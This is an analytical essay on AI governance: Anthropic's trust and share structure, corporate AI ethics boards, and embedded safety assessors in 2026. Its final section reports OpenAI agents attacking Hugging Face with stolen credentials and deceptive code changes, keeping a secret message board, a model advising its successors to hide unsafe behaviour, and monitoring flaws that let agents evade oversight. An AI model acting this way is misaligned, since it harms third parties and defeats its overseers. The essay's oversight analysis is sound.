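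The trust has also lost its best-known experts on AI safety, Matheny and Christiano, and none of the four current trustees has made a career of the subject. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi writes that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Bernanke and Fontaine may be better at noticing when a company misleads its board than when a safety test is badly designed. The trustees could hire technical staff who report only to them, as OpenAI's committee could.

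### Directors can own shares

Trustees cannot own Anthropic shares, but the directors they elect can, and Delaware law allows directors who own shares to vote on a costly delay. The founders have the most at stake. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists about 245 million shares for Dario Amodei, including some options. At the price of November's public offering, they were worth about $20 billion. The founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, so most of a loss would fall on causes they may care about as much as their own wealth.

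The trust was supposed to balance such interests by choosing directors who don't share them. Hastings is already rich and has given hundreds of millions to schools, according to Advanced Television's *Netflix’s Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025), so pay from Anthropic probably matters little to him. But this protection would be more reliable if the trustees paid their directors in cash or required them to disclose and limit their holdings.

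### Whether the trust is powerless

Stein-Perlman argued in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024) that Anthropic had asked the public to rely on a mechanism whose most important terms were secret. Shareholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust, but Anthropic had not published the trust agreement or the exact conditions under which they could do so. If a few large investors could assemble the required majority, they could strip the trustees of their power if the trustees used it against them.

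Anthropic's general counsel answered part of this by explaining, according to an update from Stein-Perlman, that Amazon and Google owned no voting shares. They could not elect directors or count towards the majority needed to rewrite the trust's rules. This kept two of the investors with the strongest commercial interests out of the vote, but it also gave every remaining shareholder, including the founders, a larger share of it.

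The update also revealed that Matheny had left months earlier over a possible conflict of interest, or the appearance of one, and criticized Anthropic for not making his departure widely known. Leaving was the right response to a conflict, and an auditor would have done the same. But outsiders who had been reassured by his presence no longer had that reason for confidence, and might not have known it.

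The trustees have some power, since they have elected four directors and anyone who wants to overrule them must first gather a large coalition. Similarly, a president has real power even though Congress can impeach her. However, impeachment has published rules, whereas outsiders could not tell how hard it would be to strip the trust of its power. Shareholders' ability to override the trustees can also constrain them without being used, if trustees avoid decisions that they expect shareholders to reverse.

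The criticism that the trustees were slow is partly fair. They elected their first director in 2024, a second in 2025 and two more in 2026. Some of the delay was intended, since the design gave them seats in stages, and they reached a majority before the final deadline of 2027. But the design doesn't explain why a board seat was empty after Kreps left, or why the trustees took more than a year to replace either of the two trustees who had left by spring 2024.

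By October 2026 the charter no longer contained a way to override the trust without its consent, and loops inferred that the mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which was still private. The charter also referred to a private voting agreement, and loops suspected that the trust was a party to it. That agreement could oblige the trustees to elect particular people, which would give them less power over the board than they appeared to have. On 22 October, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Swiss reprint from The Wall Street Journal, similarly described the trust as opaque at a time when Anthropic was asking the public for money.

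Anthropic filed its prospectus four days later. By thezvi's reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, while outside investors alone can't. That answers the original fear that investors would remove the trustees to protect their profits. But the founders run Anthropic, so the trust is now vulnerable to the people it is supposed to check.

Employees might refuse to help the founders overrule the trustees, since many joined Anthropic for its promises about safety. The number of votes each employee has also depends almost entirely on how many of their shares they have pledged to charity, so those with the most votes don't necessarily have the most to gain. Still, OpenAI's staff overwhelmingly backed Sam Altman against his board in 2023, and they had to threaten to resign to do it. Anthropic's employees would have a formal vote.

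### The dropped pledge of February 2026

In earlier versions of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

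A serious argument for the change is that if Anthropic stopped alone, less careful developers might build the same systems a few months later, and Anthropic would lose the money and influence it uses to make AI safer. The argument against it is that a company most needs a binding promise when a rival is close behind, because the temptation to cut corners is strongest then. Under the new rule, almost any competitive pressure could justify continuing.

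An overseer that protects a company's mission should have had an opinion on this policy change. The policy then in force required the board to approve changes in consultation with the trust, whose trustees at the time were Shah, Fontaine and Cuéllar. Neither their advice nor each director's vote is publicly known. No trustee or director is known to have resigned in protest. Bahl and Robinson had left the month before, but their departure is weak evidence of a disagreement because their terms had ended.

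The trustees had limited means to stop the change. Narasimhan had not yet joined the board, so the trust had appointed at most three of the six directors, and those three could not have outvoted the Amodeis and Razavi. But the trustees could have published a dissent, asked their directors to vote no, or replaced any who refused. They also had a fourth director to choose within weeks, and could have picked a critic of the policy if they were unhappy with it. They chose Narasimhan, the head of a drug company, who has experience of needing a regulator's approval before selling a product but had no public record on pauses in AI development.

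One would expect silence from trustees who agreed with the change, but also from trustees who objected privately and lost or who thought an objection would be useless. How much an outsider should infer from the silence depends on how likely she thinks it is that a strong trust would have agreed.

Let *a* be the probability that a strong trust would have accepted the new policy, and assume that it would have objected in public otherwise. A weak trust would have stayed silent whatever it thought. An observer who starts out 50% sure that the trust is strong should put that chance, after the silence, at

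P(strong | silence) = *a* / (1 + *a*).

Someone who finds Anthropic's argument convincing might set *a* at 90%, which lowers her belief only to about 47%. Someone who thinks any serious overseer would have fought to keep the pledge might set *a* at 40%, which lowers her belief to about 29%. The same silence therefore leaves Anthropic's supporters and critics further apart than before, even though neither reasoned badly.

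The trustees could settle much of this with a short yearly statement listing the major decisions on which Anthropic consulted them and whether they agreed. They could leave out commercial secrets. If they disclosed that they had supported the February change, they would at least be answerable for it. *The Filing*, a blog post on thesythesis.ai, reports that the trust can also request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports. If that is accurate, the trustees could request a review and announce the request, which would give outsiders something to observe.

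### Five classes of shares

Anthropic announced on 1 June 2026 that it had confidentially filed for an initial public offering. It published its prospectus on 26 October, and its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the company sold about 980 million shares at $83 each. The offering raised $81.3 billion, which CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* calls a record.

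Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus, divides the shares into five classes, which separate votes from money:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and staff | One per share | Yes |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | Almost none | Yes |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes four of seven directors | No |
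| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the other three directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | No |

The single Class F share keeps 50.1% of the votes however many new shares Anthropic sells. A majority of the seven founders decides how to vote it, so four people can decide any general vote of shareholders. The arrangement will eventually end, and thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. Until then, the public chooses no directors, the founders choose three, and the trust chooses four.

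Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, also compares Anthropic with the New York Times Company. The newspaper company is the closest parallel, because a family trust holds most of the special shares used to elect most of its directors. But unlike Anthropic's trustees, the family also owns a valuable stake in the company, so it loses money when the directors make a bad decision.

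Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a controlled company because the trust can elect a majority of the board, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. This exempts Anthropic from the requirement to have a majority of independent directors and allows managers to sit on the committee that nominates directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carries a Reuters report, lists Daniela Amodei as a member of Anthropic's nominating committee. The trustees can compensate for the exemption by applying their own, stricter test of independence to the four directors they elect.

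KSL's report also covers a new committee for safety and risk. SaferAI had marked Anthropic down for having none, so this is a formal improvement. The committee's value will depend on who sits on it and whether it can block decisions. A stock market listing also gives Anthropic's independent directors the stronger legal presumption of disinterestedness that Delaware created in 2025.

### Why investors might fear a strong trust

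The prospectus warns buyers about the trust. It says Anthropic may make decisions that conflict with its "short, medium or long-term financial interests" (quoted in The Straits Times), which could reduce the value of the shares. To serve its mission, the company may delay or abandon profitable opportunities. The interests of the trust and the founders may differ from those of other shareholders, who will find it hard to remove directors or accept a takeover that the founders oppose.

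Investors have reason to take these warnings seriously. The trustees own no shares, so they lose no money by ordering a needless delay, and public shareholders can't replace them. Anthropic has also committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all on computing, with almost $70 billion due within a year. It owes this money whether or not a new model is on sale, so a long delay could do lasting damage even though the company has more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments.

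Fried (2026) names this danger after Ben & Jerry's in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. Unilever bought the ice-cream maker in 2000 and agreed to leave its social mission to an independent board, which later sued Unilever over the sale of the Israeli business. Fried argues that companies take a risk when they install guardians of a mission, and that this risk can explain why Anthropic adopted a "kill switch" with which a large majority of investors could remove the trust. Investors could value the kill switch because it lets them override the trust, which is also why Stein-Perlman distrusted it. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes he discusses.

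Before the prospectus appeared, PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) also named the trust's survival as one of the main unknowns. It gave Anthropic's governance a score of 8.0 and expected the filing to move that score to between 5.5 and 8.5, the widest range on its scorecard.

A strong trust can also save shareholders money. An investor might value Anthropic at $1.1 trillion, roughly the value of its existing shares at the offering price. If she thinks there is a 10% chance each year that the trustees will force a delay that destroys a tenth of that value, she expects them to cost shareholders $11 billion a year. If she also thinks the trustees lower the yearly chance of a disaster that would destroy half the company's value by two percentage points, she expects them to save shareholders the same amount. With these invented figures, she should be indifferent to the trust.

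The calculation leaves out people who own no shares. If an unsafe model caused $2 trillion of damage to others and Anthropic had to pay for only part of it, the share price would not reflect the rest. An investor could then reasonably want a weaker trust than the public does, even if both agreed about the risks, so better information wouldn't remove the conflict.

Investors bought eagerly. Anthropic priced its shares above the planned range of $70 to $78, and Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that they closed at just over $97 on the first day. Buyers may have decided that the trust would protect the company from disasters. They may equally have decided that it would never get in the way, or hardly considered it because they were so keen to own shares in a fast-growing company.

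Dario Amodei also promised that day that Anthropic would take as long as it needed to be confident that its systems were safe, and that it "will not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. That seems stricter than the policy Anthropic adopted in February. By thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the company will slow the most advanced development only as part of an industry-wide effort, not on its own. If keeping the promise ever means letting a rival get ahead, the trust's directors could hold Amodei to it, provided that the trustees have filled all four of the trust's board seats.

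## Advisory councils at Google, DeepMind and Axon

Technology companies have usually given their ethics councils much less power than Anthropic's trustees, who can elect directors, or OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. Google announced an ethics council in March 2019 and ended it nine days later. DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, got an ethics board as part of the sale, but its members' names were still secret five years later. Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, often took its ethics board's advice until 2022, when it announced an armed drone over the board's objections and nine members resigned.

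### Nine days at Google

Walker (2019), in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, introduced Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March. Kent Walker, the company's president of global affairs, wanted outside views on difficult subjects such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. The council would meet four times that year, and Google planned to publish a summary of its discussions. It had eight members:

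- Alessandro Acquisti, an economist at Carnegie Mellon University who studies privacy
- Bubacarr Bah, a mathematician at the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences in South Africa
- Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher at the University of Bath
- William Burns, a former US deputy secretary of state
- Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at the University of Oxford
- Dyan Gibbens, who ran Trumbull, a startup working on automation and drones for energy and defence
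- Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank
- De Kai, a computer scientist at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology

None of the biographies of the eight council members in Google (2019) mentions a job at Google. The members might well have passed an independence checklist like the ones stock exchanges use, although the biographies don't cover research grants or contracts.

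Many Google employees rejected the council. Business Insider reported that a group called Googlers Against Transphobia published a letter on 1 April demanding that Google remove James, who had called transgender women "biological males". The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Letter from Google employees calling for the removal of Kay Cole James* (2019) credits the letter to 2,476 employees, and Common Dreams (2019) also counted more than 300 outside supporters. Critics also objected to the Heritage Foundation's scepticism about climate change and to Gibbens's work on drones, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*.

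Acquisti withdrew within days, saying the council wasn't the right forum for him. Google ended the council (ATEAC) on 4 April. In a note now at the top of Walker's announcement, Google wrote that "in the current environment, ATEAC can't function as we wanted" and promised to find other ways of getting outside opinions.

The staff objected mostly to James's views, rather than to any lack of independence from Google's management. But in their letter they also accused Google of valuing "proximity to power" over the wellbeing of trans people and immigrants. This was a complaint about independence, because if Google had chosen James to please conservative politicians, her seat would have served the company's interests however she voted. The signatories couldn't prove that motive, and Google could answer that a council advising on technology for everyone needs conservatives.

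Only about 2.5% of the roughly 100,000 people then employed by Google's parent company signed, compared with 97% at OpenAI in 2023. Such a small share could prevail because Google lost very little by ending a council that had never met. MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google’s AI ethics council* (2019) observed that the council was supposed to help Google's public image. Once the council became an embarrassment, Google had less reason to defend it.

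### DeepMind's hidden board

The day after Google announced its council, Shead (2019) pointed out in *Google Announced An AI Advisory Council* that DeepMind's ethics board remained "shrouded in mystery". The public didn't know who belonged to it or what it had decided.

A secret board can still be independent in practice. Its members can speak bluntly in private, and the public can't petition to remove people it can't name. But people outside the company can't tell whether the board is independent, because a company can truthfully announce that it has an ethics board whether that board argues with management every month or has never met. They have to take the company's word for it, which oversight is supposed to make unnecessary.

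In May 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported that DeepMind's leaders had negotiated for years to give the laboratory a more independent legal structure, possibly like a nonprofit's, and that Google had ended the talks. This persistence suggests that DeepMind's leaders, who were well placed to judge, didn't think the ethics board protected them enough, although they may also have wanted autonomy for other reasons. Google owned the laboratory and paid for its research, so it had little reason to give up control. Even if it had agreed, DeepMind would still have needed somebody's money and computers, and a supplier of both can have a lot of power. When OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI with both, offered jobs to him and the company's staff, and he was reinstated within days.

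Google could have protected its research secrets and still named the board's members, explained who appointed them and published how often they had objected. Without this information, even well-informed outsiders have no basis for judging the board's independence.

### Axon and the armed drone

Axon set up its AI ethics board in 2018 and promised one or two public reports a year. The first eight members included a police chief, a sheriff, academics and privacy specialists. The board could only advise, but it was often heeded. Axon kept facial recognition off its body cameras and withdrew a tool for collecting data from social media. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), the members claimed some credit for both decisions but acknowledged that Axon had rejected their advice at other times.

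The board spent more than a year considering a drone armed with a Taser. Axon proposed a small pilot study in which police would use the drone only where an officer might otherwise fire a gun. In spring 2022 the board voted 8–4 to recommend against the pilot. It also specified the controls Axon would need if it went ahead anyway, and began work on a public report.

On 24 May a gunman attacked an elementary school in Uvalde, Texas. Nine days later Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, announced a much larger plan. Axon would develop remotely operated drones, stationed in schools and other public places, to incapacitate an attacker in less than 60 seconds. It would also develop a network of cameras that people and AI would monitor. The board had never considered this use, and had warned Axon for years against constant surveillance. Its chair, the law professor Barry Friedman, told The Markup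 (*Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, 2023) that he had begged Smith to consult the board first, as its operating principles required.

According to the technology news site Protocol, Axon's press release mentioned the board's earlier opposition only after about 1,200 words. Hours later, after a hostile public reaction, Axon posted the board's full criticism on Twitter. On 6 June nine board members resigned, writing that they had "lost faith in Axon's ability to be a responsible partner". Axon paused the project the same day.

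Balsamo (2022) reports in *Company halts plans for Taser drone* that Smith defended himself by saying he had wanted to "initiate a conversation" about a possible way to save lives. Smith also regretted that members had left before he could address their technical questions. Friedman replied that there was no emergency, since Axon was at least a couple of years from having a product. This is convincing because a few weeks of consultation would hardly have delayed the drone. Smith could also have discussed the idea publicly without first committing Axon to develop it.

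### What a resignation proves

The resignations are good evidence that the nine were independent of management, because a member who wanted above all to please Axon wouldn't have resigned and publicly accused it of betraying its values. Only eight of the board's twelve members had voted against the pilot, so at least one of the nine who resigned had not. That person was probably objecting to the new plan or to the way Axon had bypassed the board.

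Members who resigned from Axon's board gave up little money. Schuett and colleagues report that Axon paid members $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended, or about $15,000 a year with two meetings. Some members, particularly those known for defending civil liberties, might have damaged their reputations more by staying than by resigning. The resignations don't show how the same people would have acted if they had held valuable shares in Axon.

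Before they resigned, the members could see which products Axon was considering, warn the public about them and argue with the company's leaders. Afterward, they could respond only to what Axon disclosed, and Axon could choose their successors. They also lost the ability to influence the company by threatening to resign, which can last for years if the threat is not carried out.

Axon announced a bigger project even though eight members had voted against the small pilot. Nine resignations, combined with the public criticism, then led it to pause the project within a day. If the members had stayed, they could have finished their report and kept their access, but Axon would have learned that it could bypass them without consequences. An advisory board has almost no influence over a company that doesn't ask for its advice, so I think they were right to leave.

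The pause didn't last. Smith announced partnerships with several drone companies at a conference in Las Vegas the following year, according to The Record's *Axon still wants to put Taser drones in your kid’s school*. By April 2023 Axon was again describing drones and robots with "less-lethal" weapons as a long-term opportunity, and in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots. Axon hadn't sold any Taser drones by that September.

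The former members kept criticising the plan, and in January 2023 they published a report recommending that any such drone require approval from local lawmakers and meet standards of accuracy and safety, and that a person always make the decision to use force. They also warned that officers who see people only as figures on a screen might use force more readily. Axon had never been obliged to follow their advice, and after they left the board it no longer had to meet them.

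### Testing a design for ethics boards

Schuett and colleagues set out five choices for a company that wants an AI ethics board: its responsibilities, legal structure, membership, way of making decisions, and resources. The first is fairly simple in these cases, since Google and Axon both wanted advice on ethics. The other four show larger differences:

| Design choice | Google's council | DeepMind's board | Axon's board |
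|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Outside advisers whom Google could dismiss together | Part of the 2014 sale; terms secret | Outside advisers with written operating principles |
| Members | Eight, named by Google for 2019 | Secret | Eight at first, twelve by 2022 |
| Decisions | Advisory | Secret | Advisory, with a promise of consultation |
| Resources | Four planned meetings | Secret | Two meetings a year, modest fees and research staff from outside Axon |

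Schuett and colleagues endorse no single legal structure, but they point out that a contract with a separate organisation can bind the company, as with Meta's Oversight Board. A contract could have helped at Axon, whose operating principles required consultation but gave the board no way to enforce it. A binding vote on the pilot might not have been enough, because Smith announced a different project. The board would have needed a binding right to review any armed drone before Axon committed to it. Schuett and colleagues concede that even then, a company can break the contract and pay the penalty.

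The paper suggests that a special committee should often choose the first members, because a company that appoints them itself may choose badly. Google's experience supports this. A committee that included some staff would probably have learned of the objections to James before the announcement, and could have chosen someone else or prepared a defence. But Axon also appointed its first members directly, and they were willing to oppose it. A good selection process therefore makes a credible board more likely but is not essential.

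Protecting individual members from dismissal still leaves a company in control if it can dissolve the board. Schuett and colleagues argue that nobody should be able to remove a member for her decisions. That rule wouldn't have protected the members of Google's council, because Google ended the whole council at once.

Outside funding and staff are more useful. The Policing Project, a centre at New York University that Friedman founded, organised the Axon board's meetings, did research and drafted its reports. Axon couldn't reassign those researchers when the board became inconvenient. Friedman also had unusual influence, because he chaired the board while his centre prepared its work.

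Where a board can't bind the company, the paper suggests that pressure can come from publicity, resignations, employee protests and shareholder campaigns. Axon faced at least three of these. The Jubitz Family Foundation, a shareholder that promotes nonviolence, proposed that Axon stop developing the drones. Axon answered that a drone could probably have replaced lethal force in 57% of fatal police shootings, but didn't share its analysis when The Markup asked. A board with access to the company's data could have checked that figure. At Google, employee protests ended the council instead of strengthening it, so a company can't assume that its staff will support its ethics board.

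The paper uses examples to illustrate a set of options but doesn't test which designs work, and three cases can't show that either. The cases do suggest that a right to be consulted achieves little unless somebody can enforce it.

### What replaced them

In September 2022 Axon introduced an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council of academics and community leaders. The Markup found a year later that an Axon executive vice president led the council, that its operating principles weren't public and that Axon's website no longer carried the old board's reports. Axon has since made available a 2023 report by the new council. Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation* calls the council independent but says it reviews only "a limited number of early stage products per year". If Axon chooses those products, it can avoid unwelcome advice by leaving a product out of review instead of overruling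 the council.

Axon returned to facial recognition in December 2025, after the old board had persuaded it to give the technology up in 2019. Ada Derana's *AI-powered police body cameras get tested in Canada* (2025), an Associated Press report, describes a trial in Edmonton in which about 50 officers wore cameras that checked faces against police watch lists of some 7,000 people. Smith called the trial early field research and said the technology had become much more accurate. Friedman asked Axon to publish the evidence, which he could have requested before the trial began if he had still been chair of the board.

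Google DeepMind, the division that now includes DeepMind, relies on internal bodies. In 2023 Schuett and colleagues described an Institutional Review Committee, apparently made up of employees, which oversaw the laboratory's human rights policy and helped decide how to release AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. The division's February 2025 safety framework listed two internal councils among the bodies that could approve its response to a dangerous model, one for responsibility and safety and one for the risks of highly capable AI. Such groups can see far more than Google's outside advisers would have seen in four meetings a year, but the public rarely learns when they object. Most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored likewise mention no overseer outside the board.

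Two people who worked with Axon's old board argue that companies' own ethics advisers aren't enough. Max Isaacs, a lawyer at the Policing Project, told The Markup that it was "very problematic" to rely on companies' own advisory boards to address the harms of their products. Ryan Calo, one of the nine who resigned, argued that ethics needs law as a backstop, because a company can ignore ethical advice when it conflicts with profit. In *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*, Guariglia (2026) warned that Americans still have no laws protecting them if the police decide to use armed drones. Three weeks before that warning, in November 2026, Axon announced a $1.2 billion deal to become the exclusive distributor of Skydio's drones to police in the United States and Canada (Roebuck, 2026, *Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police in U.S*).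 Police use these drones to see a scene before officers arrive, so the deal doesn't show that Axon has revived the Taser drone.

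## Outside assessors and audit laws in 2026

Axon could keep a product away from its ethics advisers by not asking them about it. OpenAI and Anthropic have similar control over the outside assessors who began working inside the companies in 2026, because each company decides whom to admit and what to show them. These assessors can't stop a release, but they can examine a company's systems for themselves and, within the limits of a contract, tell the public what they found.

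Outside testing is older than these arrangements, and OpenAI has let other organisations test early versions of its models since GPT-4. The GPT-5 tests covered deception, cyberattacks and planning laboratory work. Those testers mainly studied the model itself, while an embedded assessor can also study how the company trained the model, what its monitoring systems recorded and how its staff responded.

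### Six days with the Hugging Face records

OpenAI let three outsiders investigate how its agents had behaved after they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Two worked for METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of advanced AI, and the third was Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. The magazine Mother Jones reports that they had only two days on site at first but were invited back twice, for a total of six days.

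They examined only events from 7 to 13 July, so they couldn't determine what managers or the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) knew about the warning signs in May and June. They also couldn't question the model mainly responsible for the attack. OpenAI had shut it down and locked it away, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either.

The three investigators couldn't read the records of hundreds of agents in six days, so they gave most of the reading to other AI agents. They estimated that this would have cost about $400,000 at OpenAI's public prices, and OpenAI paid for it. The investigators mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had played a minor part in the attack. Their report acknowledged that such agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or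 hard to understand.

In one episode, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a harmless-sounding description. The AI agent that summarised the episode didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators had a second AI agent check the summary, and it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because the other attackers had approved the behaviour. The investigators found no sign that either agent had deliberately played down the deception. Even so, an accountant could hardly rely on assistants supplied by her client, especially one who had taken part in the events under review.

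The report is more credible on the questions it covered because the investigators disclosed these weaknesses themselves and OpenAI invited them back when the first set of data proved inadequate. But OpenAI chose the period and controlled the time on site, and a longer stay would have let people do more of the reading.

### Flaws in OpenAI's monitoring

METR and Redwood also ran a separate pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. It began the day the company told the public that its agents were responsible for the attack. Each organisation sent one researcher. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, the two could study internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They had an escort on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises.

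METR and Redwood found several new flaws in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents avoid monitoring for hundreds of their actions. Another could have let OpenAI's Codex agents, which write software, bypass security restrictions and act with all of their users' permissions. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes. The review covered the monitoring system as it stood on 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it.

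This is the best evidence so far that embedding outsiders improves safety. In three weeks, two visitors found serious problems that the company's own engineers had missed. They were able to find them because they could read the code, which outside testers of the finished product cannot do.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, which appeared on 22 October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers couldn't independently disclose that it had done so.

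OpenAI had a good reason to withhold the details, since a precise description of a flaw can help an attacker. Secrecy about the redactions themselves is harder to defend, because readers who don't know that a paragraph is missing may take the summary as complete instead of trusting it a little less. METR and Redwood said they expected greater transparency in future work.

### Anthropic's agreement with METR

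On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to letting outside evaluators work inside it with the same kind of access as employees. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day. Neither company had yet settled what this access would include, and CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access*, another Reuters report, describes hard negotiations. Both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets. On 14 October METR publicly proposed that developers allow private staff interviews and prompt publication, and let assessors explain any redactions and limits on access.

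Anthropic announced its terms the next day in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encouraged its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who study the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

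METR can publish its own conclusions about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic gave up the right to veto them. Anthropic can still require redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data and legally privileged advice. METR can tell readers what kind of information was removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified. METR lacked this right in OpenAI's earlier pilot.

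Model architecture, the technical design of a model, is off limits to METR. It is a reasonable trade secret, but it matters to the dispute over visible reasoning because it affects how much of a model's thinking people can read. METR may be able to test whether a model's written reasoning matches its behaviour, but it will find it harder to judge whether a new design makes such tests less reliable.

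Other evaluators at Anthropic get less. The company is developing three levels of access, with METR alone at the highest:

- At the first level, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- At the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public.
- At the third, they have access much like an employee's, with similar publication rights to the second level.

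SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is at the first level. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic could refuse to let SecureBio publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and talking to Hugging Face.

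Anthropic compared METR's position to that of government examiners who work permanently inside large banks. Unlike a bank, which can't remove its examiners, Anthropic can end its arrangement with METR. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs pointed out that large banks get whole teams of examiners, and warned that six people who receive as much material as employees will spend most of their time keeping up with it. The six METR staff do at least have months or years to learn the company, whereas the Hugging Face investigators had days.

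### OpenAI's four agreements

A month later, on 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. Apollo Research studies whether AI models deceive the people who train and use them. Transluce is a nonprofit laboratory that investigates how models behave. Goodfire is a company that specialises in interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model.

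| Assessor | What it examines | What OpenAI lets it use | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research (six people, four months) | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' safeguards, and whether anyone would notice | Relevant code, data, training records and unfinished versions of models; employees whom OpenAI authorises | Two reports, after redactions |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second study, of monitoring, still lacks an agreed scope | Versions of the model and records from that run | Findings, after redactions |
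| Transluce (six weeks from early December) | How good OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour are | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests and safety documents; some researchers | One report, on released models only, after redactions |
| Goodfire | Models' inner workings during training, to find and fix faults | Internal models and systems | Lessons and findings, though it works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

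METR will study reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model earns rewards for successful behaviour and can learn to cheat for them. Apollo's work concerns a problem OpenAI had already found. During its training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes that advised its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

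Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and desks. OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

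OpenAI sees Transluce's report before publication and can ask for redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a large gap, because the models that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased and in an internal test. But the SSC will receive the complete, unredacted findings, and Transluce can complain directly to the committee about access or redactions.

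A report that managers can't edit could help the SSC, which otherwise gets most of its information from managers. It will be most useful if the committee's members ask the assessors what they couldn't see.

Under a different restriction, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. For example, if an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week, Apollo can publish this if it finds the gap in the logs. If it doesn't have the logs and OpenAI won't confirm the account, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from false rumours, but it also lets the company block employees' claims against it when Apollo can't verify them another way.

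OpenAI also promised Apollo not to withhold or redact material just because it is unfavourable. It may still withhold information because of technical difficulty, security risks or intellectual property. Outsiders often won't be able to tell the real reason, since the same document can reveal both a trade secret and a mistake. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) therefore stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work.

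### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. This is strong evidence that OpenAI fell short of Altman's promise, because Transluce had just negotiated the terms and had strong reason to keep a good relationship with the company.

Sydney Von Arx, who had pointed out that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages, told Boise State Public Radio that she also wanted them to interview staff freely because employees "tell you what you're missing". Assessors can request a document only if they know or suspect that it exists. In May, someone at OpenAI had noticed the agents' secret message board without understanding it. An assessor might have learned of this through a casual conversation, but would not have through a formal request.

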